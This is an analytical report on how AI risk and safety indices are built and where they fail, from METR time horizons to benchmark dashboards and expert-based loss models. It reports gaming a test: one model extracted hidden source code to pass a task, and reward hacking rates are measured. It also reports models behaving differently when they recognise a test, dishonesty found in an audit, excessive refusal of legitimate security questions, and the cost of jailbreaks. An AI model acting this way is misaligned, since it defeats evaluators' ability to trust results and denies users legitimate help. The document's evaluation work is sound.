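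The same multiple of human time can also correspond to different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

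### How much the scores depend on method

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its model. A mathematical penalty, known as regularization, had made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) then tested other choices. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied considerably:

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
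|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated length of tasks | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has not published | 7 h 11 min |
| Using only unpublished tasks and adjusting for errors in length | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is especially odd because better performance on easy tasks lowers the score. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to determine where the curve should cross 50%, so results on very short tasks have a large influence on the crossing point.

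METR considers the adjustment for errors in length very uncertain, and most of the alternatives it tried stayed within the published confidence interval. But that interval is wide, running from 5 to 66 hours according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. A rule that applied to models with a horizon above 10 hours would cover Opus 4.6 in the first row of the table but in none of the other rows.

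The choice of tasks matters at least as much. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of each GPT-4 version therefore more than doubled, although the models had not changed. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and had estimated the rest. It now calls measured horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

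Cheating can have an even larger effect. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

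The choice of how to count cheating even affects the ranking, since Sol comes slightly below Opus 4.6 on the standard method and far above it on the others. If a risk index treats a longer horizon as more risk and counts cheating as failure, a model can lower its apparent risk by cheating more. Counting cheating as success isn't a good solution, because exploiting a faulty test doesn't show that a model can do the work. An index would do better to record capability and cheating separately.

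Results can also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work on a test. METR chooses a harness for each model using a small set of practice tasks, and adjusts it if failures don't reflect the model's ability. Using the same harness for every model makes them easier to compare. But the most effective harness may be more relevant to estimating risk, since people who want to misuse a model can choose the software that makes it most capable. An index of models and an index of complete systems could therefore reasonably use different results from the same test.

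It is also unclear whether success on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, carries over to ordinary work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in the update and found that models were still weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

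Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations of the METR trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. These data are a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of autonomous research. They are less reassuring about risks such as hacking, where an attacker can often check automatically whether an attempt has worked.

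### Do safety benchmarks measure something else?

An index could combine capability scores with safety tests, but this helps only if the two measure different things. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, using the models of the time. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

The researchers collected the results of 27 base models, which had only general training, and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results along which the models differed most. They used each model's value on this combination as its capability score. For the chat models, the combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability scores and results on each safety benchmark. This correlation compares two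 rankings and runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). They also correlated training compute with each safety benchmark, using the 21 chat models for which they had compute estimates.

They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. The results for the chat models included:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
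| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass its rules | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
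| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.675. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated with general capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely related to capability or compute.

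A benchmark's name was a poor guide to which half it belonged in. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral problem, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. The scoring formula can also matter. The Brier score of the models' probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated.

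The evidence is strongest for the large correlations. With 26 models, a correlation must be about 0.39 or more for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the figures for Discrim-Eval and Human Jailbreaks are compatible with no relation. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good; random scores would have a low correlation with capability too.

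The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to well over 100 billion. Capability may predict much less about safety among a few leading models, just as surgical scores ranked heart-valve patients less well once doctors had selected similar patients. The correlations can also change as developers adopt new training methods. Ren and colleagues note that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something distinct from general performance but had come to follow it. They recommend checking the correlations again as training changes, so their 2024 figures should not be used as constants in a current index.

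### When a correlation with capability is good

A strong correlation with capability supports a measure of hazard but weakens a measure of safety. The WMDP benchmark, for example, consists of questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. More capable models tended to answer more of these questions correctly, with correlations of 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they counted correct answers against the model.

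This is the best evidence in the study for using general capability as a proxy for risk. A regulator without a test of dangerous knowledge could have used the capability score to rank these models roughly correctly, and compute would have worked about as well. However, WMDP tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model that answers them correctly may not be able to help anyone through the practical steps of an attack.

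For a safety benchmark, the same correlation means that the score provides little information beyond capability. A developer can raise the score by training a larger model, which may also know more about weapons. The higher score can reflect a real improvement, such as repeating fewer misconceptions, but it is not evidence that the developer has offset the new dangers.

When an index combines the two kinds of measure, an increase in one can therefore offset an increase in the other. Suppose risk equals the score for dangerous knowledge minus the score for truthfulness. An older model scores 40 on knowledge and 45 on truthfulness, and a newer one scores 70 and 75. Both get a risk score of −5, although the newer model has far more knowledge of weapons and may score higher on truthfulness only because it has more general knowledge.

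One remedy is to compare each model's safety score with the score expected at its level of capability. If the newer model scores 75 on truthfulness and equally capable models usually do too, its adjusted score is zero and its estimated risk is not reduced. If it scored 85, the extra 10 points might reflect something the developer did specifically for safety. The hazard score should not be adjusted this way, because dangerous knowledge is no less dangerous when every equally capable model has it. Whether a model reveals that knowledge to users depends on its safeguards, which can differ greatly between equally capable models.

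## Test-based evidence: risk indices built from AI safety benchmarks

Several organisations run the same safety tests on many AI models and combine the results into a score or grade. These indices are bespoke because their designers chose the tests for advanced AI. The tests cover behaviour that general capability scores leave out, such as whether a model helps with dangerous requests or lies under pressure. But a test result is not a record of harm, and the designers have to decide how much each test counts.

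### Averages and weak spots

The simplest rule is an average. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a Risk Index in late 2025 that gives each model the mean of its results on six tests:

| Test | Behaviour that raises the score |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | Answering biology questions that could also help someone cause harm |
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to attempts to bypass the model's rules |
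| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on hard academic questions |
| MASK | Giving deliberately false answers under pressure |
| Machiavelli | Deceiving or exploiting others in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Taking intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

The index runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. It was second in the same organisation's capability rankings at the time, behind Gemini 3 Pro, which came only ninth on risk. A regulator who used general capability as a proxy for risk would have rated these two models as similarly risky.

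However, equal weights let changes offset each other even when few people would consider them equally important. If a model's score on the virology questions rose from 10 to 70, its index would rise by only 10 points, and a 60-point drop in its overconfidence on academic questions would cancel that rise.

A model's average safety score can hide a very low score on one risk. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2026) ranks 14 models by their mean score on nine safety benchmarks, on which higher scores are safer. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked first but tied for the lowest score on manipulation, 1.11 out of 100. GPT-4o ranked second and had the highest manipulation score, 33.33.

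Other rules give more weight to a low result. The geometric mean multiplies the nine results and takes the ninth root. A worst-case rule keeps only the lowest. Applied to the published results, the three rules give:

| Rule | Kimi-K2-Thinking | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| Geometric mean | 51.4 | 69.6 |
| Lowest result | 1.1 | 33.3 |

Under the geometric mean, Kimi falls from first place to eleventh.

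The right rule for combining scores depends on how harm occurs. A mean makes sense if every test measures the same kind of loss, because a smaller loss on one test then offsets a larger one on another. If an attacker can choose where to strike, the weakest result matters most. The geometric mean is a compromise between these two rules, but it is unstable when a score is near zero. All the manipulation scores are multiples of 1/90, so the test probably had 90 cases and Kimi probably passed one of them. Passing three more would raise Kimi's geometric mean from 51 to 60 and its ordinary mean by only 0.4. If Kimi had passed none, its geometric mean would be zero.

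The overall scores also hide a possible trend. Three models released between May 2024 and January 2025 scored 32–33% on manipulation, while three reasoning models released in 2025 scored below 5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning also helps a model deceive. That is plausible, but three reasoning models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from everything else that changed.

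### A dashboard for the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, present an index organised around these risks. They ran 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models in September 2026.

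The procedure has four steps:

1. The program gives the model each item as published. It records the result but leaves it out of the score, because the model may have seen the item in training.
2. It changes the wording, the tone or the framing of the item, or asks the model to reconsider its answer.
3. It places the request in an invented workplace, with instructions for the assistant, documents and earlier messages.
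4. It scores the responses from steps 2 and 3 on a scale where higher is safer. Some benchmarks have fixed answers, and for the others two AI models act as judges.

Each risk's published score is the average of its benchmark scores, and the overall score is the average of the four risk scores. This gives some tests far more weight than others. Loss of control has only one test, a set of forced-choice questions on topics such as power-seeking and self-preservation, and it counts as much toward the overall score as all eleven manipulation tests together.

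Some of those eleven seem only distantly related to any systemic risk. One tests whether the model corrects a famous quotation attributed to the wrong person. Another is a mid-twentieth-century questionnaire for detecting authoritarian personalities in people, so it may not measure the same thing in a language model.

Averaging also hides differences within a category. The weapons score averages results from HarmBench, which contains direct requests for chemical or biological harm, and SOSBench, which contains requests for help specific enough to be useful in practice. Google's models scored 97.2 on HarmBench and 24.6 on SOSBench, which average to 60.9, a B−. The SOSBench score is more informative for anyone worried about weapons.

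These figures come from the dashboard's worst-case view, which scores each item by its lowest result across the altered versions. The 18 models scored 15 to 37 points lower in this view than in the average view. The worst-case view also separated models with similar averages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, averaged 72.42 and Gemma 4 31B averaged 72.35, but their worst-case scores were 35.83 and 50.28.

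Part of such a drop follows from the arithmetic of worst-case scoring. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, at random, on each of five versions of an item. Its average score is 90, but its worst-case score is 59, because it passes all five versions of only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of items. A model that always failed the same 10% of items would score 90 under both rules. The size of the drop therefore reflects how scattered the failures are. This matters because a determined user can rephrase a request, but a large drop doesn't necessarily mean that the average missed a serious weakness.

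### Combining safety with capability

A model that agrees to help with a cyberattack is more dangerous if it is good at hacking. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, therefore scores models on both capability and safety in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It uses the two scores to derive a Risk Index for each domain. Its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers. Reasoning models scored much higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

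Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index on record had risen by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. But a record high cannot fall, even if most new models are safer. These percentages measure changes on the index's own scale, so a 50% rise does not mean that harm became 50% more likely. The GPT and Claude models had a low Risk Index in all four domains throughout the year.

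Concordia AI also identifies models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. This comparison is cruder than an index, but it doesn't require deciding how many points of safety offset a point of capability.

The EU dashboard lets its users make that decision with a slider. Its formula is:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general capability index, and w is the weight given to capability. The result is a weighted geometric mean of safety and lack of capability, and a higher score is better. Suppose model A has s = 90 and c = 58, and model B has s = 65 and c = 30:

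| Weight on capability (w) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.25 | 74.4 | 66.2 |
| 0.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 70.0 |

The scores are equal when 90^(1−w) × 42^w = 65^(1−w) × 70^w. Taking logarithms gives:

w = ln(90/65) / (ln(90/65) + ln(70/42)) ≈ 0.39

Model A is rated safer at weights below this one, and model B at weights above it. The tests can't show which weight is right, because that depends on how much harm each combination of safety and capability leads to.

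The order also depends on how hard the capability tests are, so it can change without any change to the models. If a new version of the capability index used harder questions and halved both models' scores, 100 − c would be 71 for A and 85 for B. At w = 0.5, A would then rank above B, 79.9 to 74.3, and the order would not flip until w reached about 0.64.

A more basic problem is that the formula multiplies two good qualities, whereas expected harm is closer to the chance of misbehaviour multiplied by the damage a model can do. Multiplying 100 − s by c gives 580 for A and 1,050 for B, so A would be the safer model, but at w = 0.5 the dashboard ranks B as safer. It would also give a model that never misbehaved (s = 100) a score of only 31.6 if its capability were 90.

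Marking down capable models is still defensible. Safety tests may miss failures, and people may later find ways around a model's safeguards, so a high safety score is less reassuring when failure would do serious harm. This argument justifies giving capability some weight but doesn't determine how much. It is also a stronger argument for weighting a measure of dangerous skills than for weighting the general capability index that the dashboard uses.

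### Keeping the results separate

Another option is to publish each result in its own unit. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, does this in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and a report on each of 78 models. Its results for chemical and biological weapons give the chance that one attempted attack gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

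These units are easier to interpret than points on a scale because they describe how often something happens under stated conditions. They can also be used to estimate the risk from repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. After 20 attempts, it would be 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% for Gemini 4 Neon. The true figures could be higher if attackers learn from their failures, or lower if the developer blocks their accounts. A persistent attacker may still be likely to succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low.

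The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan announced that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is within this range, so a model's developer does not reliably predict its rate.

Turning the tracker into a single score would be difficult. It has results on weapons safeguards for 54 models but on reward hacking for only 20. An average of the available results would compare some models on different tests, and a developer's score might change only because Gray Swan had run an additional test on its model.

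Regulators can still base a decision on separate results if each has its own limit, so that a good result in one area can't offset a dangerous one in another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "yellow lines" and "red lines" as warning levels in assessing seven kinds of risk, including self-replication and collusion between models. None of the models tested by July 2025 crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but that finding doesn't extend to the far more capable models released since. Setting the limits also takes judgement, like choosing weights.

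### New weights without new data

RiskRubric, a rating system from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, shows how designers can revise an index without outcome data. It began in September 2025 with a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F, based on six categories. Catteddu (2026), the alliance's chief technology officer, announced in *RiskRubric Updates* that a category called excessive agency would replace reputation, which counted for 5% of the score. In the new version, security counts for 20%, down from 25%, and the other five categories count for 16% each. Reliability and privacy each fall from 20%, while transparency and safety each rise from 15%.

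Excessive agency means that a system goes beyond its assigned task or permissions. Adding this category can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent scores 80 in every old category but 30 for excessive agency, and another scores 75 in every old category and 90 for excessive agency. The first agent leads by 80 to 75 under the old weights but trails by 72.0 to 77.4 under the new ones.

The new category is justified because an agent that exceeds its permissions can cause harm that the old version did not measure. Catteddu also explains that the reputation category had mixed up a company's track record with its model's behaviour. But he cites no incidents or losses that support a weight of 16% rather than 5% or 40%. His claim that the new scores better represent real-world risk is therefore reasonable but unproven.

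The new version also adds a confidence index based on how many separate testing tools (scanners) contributed to a score. Using several scanners can reveal errors that one would miss. But they all use the same method and weights, so their agreement would show that the score is repeatable, not that it predicts harm. Because the revised method now covers agents and tool servers as well as models, it also adjusts scores to the type of service, which makes scores for different types harder to compare.

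### Do the indices agree?

Indices that measure the same underlying risk should rank the same models similarly. One index to compare with the EU dashboard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies rather than individual systems. They grade on evidence for 37 indicators, including whistleblowing policies, lobbying and plans for controlling very advanced AI, so a good grade doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

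Both indices rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second, DeepSeek eighth and Mistral last. Across the nine companies, the Spearman correlation between the dashboard's worst-case ranking and the institute's ranking is 0.75. The rankings differ widely in the middle. xAI is third on the dashboard, but the institute ranks it seventh and gives it an F. Meta is seventh on the dashboard and fourth in the institute's ranking. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a company with poor safety policies can release a model that does well on particular tests.

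FAR.AI, a research organisation, attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many requests) for it costing less than an estimated $14,000. Breaking the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 cost under $300, and only $24 in its weakest area. The dashboard also rates Sol as safer than Grok, but only by 65 points to 59. In cyber offence, it rates xAI's models slightly above OpenAI's, by 71.2 to 67.9.

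This may be because the dashboard rewords requests and adds a setting, while FAR.AI searches for attacks that work. A model can refuse most reworded requests and still have a flaw that a skilled attacker can find with little effort. The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is more relevant to whether they would stop such an attacker than the model's average response to a fixed set of requests.

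Indices can also agree partly because they use the same benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, Concordia AI and DeepSight all use MASK, for example, and the Future of Life Institute includes the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks among its indicators. If MASK rewards the wrong behaviour, several indices will share the error.

### What else can raise a safety score

A model can get a high safety score by refusing too many requests. Emmerson and colleagues measured this with legitimate security questions that a model ought to answer. Anthropic's models scored best on cyber-offence, at 73.3, but only 54.6 on these questions. Mistral's scored worst on cyber-offence, at 10.2, but 98.8 on the legitimate questions. Across the nine developers, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.90.

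The dashboard displays the false-refusal results but leaves them out of the grade. This is defensible for a risk index, because refusing a harmless request does not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. But the strong correlation suggests that the cyber score partly measures general caution rather than the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This matters if excessive refusals lead users to switch to a less cautious model.

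A model could also score higher because it saw the test questions in training, which is called contamination. There is little sign that memorised wording had a large effect, since no model's average fell by more than 3.1 points when the program altered the original items, and some averages rose. However, rewording doesn't detect every form of contamination. A developer who trains a model to refuse the topics in a public benchmark will also improve its results on reworded questions, perhaps without making it safer on other topics. Gray Swan avoids much of this problem by keeping its test items private, but outsiders then can't check whether the items are good.

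Altering the items creates a different error, because some of them then test something else. A human reviewer compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, the figure was 67%. Under the worst-case rule, a single faulty version can determine an item's result.

AI judges are another source of error. Researchers usually measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa:

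κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 90% of responses and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. In the dashboard study, κ was 0.78 and 0.79 between the AI judges and human reviewers, and 0.82 between two humans. These results are good evidence that AI judges can replace human ones for most of these tests. The evidence is weaker for the gravest risks, because the comparison included only five responses on loss of control, and one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 10 of the 15 sampled responses about weapons.

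Both judges also come from developers near the top of the ranking. The high overall agreement rules out a large bias towards a judge's own family of models, but not a small one. A judge from another developer, or a larger human sample for each developer, would test for this.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts, some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that this makes models harder to test before release.

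Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it recognises a test and in 20% of cases otherwise. The measured failure rate that enters the index is 20% if the model recognises no tests, 11% if it recognises half of them, and 3.8% if it recognises 90%. Its failure rate in ordinary use is 20% in all three cases. Running more tests would make the 3.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 20%.

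A more capable model may also be better at recognising tests, so its safety score could rise with capability while its behaviour in use stayed the same. This would be another way to get the "safetywashing" that Ren and colleagues described. DeepSight includes EvalFaking, a benchmark for faked good behaviour, on which its 14 models averaged 95%, but a model that recognised that benchmark could pass it too.

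Claude Opus 4.5 is the safest model on the Center for AI Safety's index, but Anthropic noted in its own audit, which the newsletter summarises, that the model tended towards evaluation awareness and dishonesty. The model's score of 33.6 could therefore be too low, although the audit doesn't show that it was wrong, and the six tests alone can't show the size of any error.

Emmerson and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with their invented workplaces. The results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85.0 on altered requests to 90.7 in the workplace scenarios, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 69.0 to 51.5. The extra context may have helped Claude identify harmful requests. Claude may also have recognised the scenarios as artificial, since a single AI model wrote all of them. In the one example that the paper prints in full, the assistant's instructions are not typical of a workplace,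 as they describe it as a propaganda system that should ignore ethical constraints.

So far, most of this evidence compares tests with other tests. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the safety report's warning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Some developers whose models scored well later had serious incidents.

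### The case for publishing these indices

Without such indices, the public would depend largely on tests that developers choose, run and summarise themselves. If two developers report good results on different benchmarks, nobody can tell which model did better. The Center for AI Safety runs the same tests on every model, so a large difference between models is informative even if the absolute scores are hard to interpret. The results are also available within weeks of a model's release, well before anyone could collect enough records of harm.

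Other researchers can repeat the tests and challenge the assumptions. Emmerson and colleagues published their code and data, so a critic who thinks one questionnaire should not determine a quarter of the score can change the weights and recalculate it. Repeating a test may still give a different result, because developers can alter a model or its safeguards after release. Publishing the code and data also doesn't ensure that readers understand the limits of a score. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 reported understanding what the score represents, but only 10 reported understanding what it doesn't represent.

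Evaluators can be more or less independent of developers. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it also tests models privately for AI companies, and it developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the Chinese developer Z.AI. Such cooperation can give evaluators technical knowledge and access that they would otherwise lack, but it can also make them somewhat less independent of the companies they assess.

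Contracts can protect an evaluator's findings. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. These terms remove the most direct ways for a developer to influence a score. They don't stop a developer from commissioning assessments only of its safer models, or from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time.

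## Expert judgement and causal models: estimating the probability of harm

Benchmark indices compare how models behave in tests, but they don't estimate how often harm will occur. Leading AI developers usually don't use such an estimate either, and instead decide what to do with a model by sorting it into a capability level. Some researchers want to add causal models, which break a harm down into the steps that lead to it and combine expert estimates of each step's probability.

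### What a capability level leaves out

OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A level is part of an if-then rule: if tests show that a model has a certain ability, the developer must put certain safeguards in place. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

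Assigning a model to a level is therefore a claim that it can do something dangerous. The level doesn't measure how many people will try to misuse the model, how many will get past its safeguards, or how much damage they will do. Suppose two models both reach the High level for cyberattacks, and 1,000 criminals try to misuse each one. If the first model's safeguards stop 99% of them and the second's stop half, 10 criminals get dangerous help from the first model and 500 get it from the second.

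Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety policies of twelve developers. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each one from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The study also calculated what a developer would score if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion:

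| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Copying other developers would help least with risk analysis, which covers probabilities. None of the twelve policies states an acceptable level of risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it sets no limit on how likely such harm may be. No policy sets a numerical limit for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, although Gray Swan already measures such rates.

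These scores are based on documents, so they are weak evidence of how safe a company is. A developer gets no credit for good practices it keeps private, but full credit for promises it breaks. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gives them 5% and 20%. SaferAI, which produced the study, promotes quantitative risk modelling and helped G42 write its policy, which came third. Anthropic has also replaced the policy the study graded. But anyone can read the policies and check the main finding, that none of them stated an acceptable probability of harm.

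### Six steps from a benchmark to an expected loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's alternative. For deliberate misuse, the method estimates:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

It has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The analysts combine types of attacker, target and method. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, common in past data and likely to change with AI.
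2. **Build a model of each scenario.** They divide the chance of success into steps that an attacker must complete, and leave out steps that are merely helpful.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** They use records of past attacks to estimate each factor in a world without useful AI, and an expert reviews the results.
4. **Choose indicators.** They match each factor with the benchmark whose tasks resemble it most closely.
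5. **Ask experts about the effect of AI.** The question takes the form: if an AI can solve this benchmark task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones, how likely is this step to succeed? Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A Bayesian network connects the factors, and a simulation calculates the range of possible losses.

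Once the experts have given their estimates, an analyst can enter a new model's benchmark results and get an expected loss. The method is therefore a bespoke index measured in dollars instead of points. It also includes the uncertainty in each input, unlike AIVSS, whose constants are single values that its designers agreed on.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. If an attacker must complete every step, the chance of success is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough, and they succeed with probabilities p and q, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, if an attacker can gain control of a computer either by stealing an administrator's password (a 40% chance) or by exploiting an unpatched flaw (a 50% chance), the attacker has a 70% chance of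 success.

The simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the loss. Each run uses only one expert's values because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed more often. Mixing different experts' answers would hide this pattern and make the total look more certain than it is.

Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review could catch errors in the baseline by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and the planted errors were large.

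### Nine scenarios of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a state agency that steals weapons designs. It uses the benchmarks Cybench, which consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

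The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine accepted. They estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In a ransomware attack, the attacker encrypts the victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. The team also ran the ransomware scenario this way, for comparison.

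The baseline for that scenario has ten criminal groups that each make 200 attacks a year. An attack has a 6.4% chance of success and costs a successful target about $0.8 million, so the expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The language model's most likely values show how AI might change the main factors:

| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
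|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of then running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of then gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65 million | $0.70 million | $0.76 million |

The individual changes are modest, but their effects multiply. The middle column is also out of date, because it is based on an AI that solves 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks, and developers have since released much more capable models.

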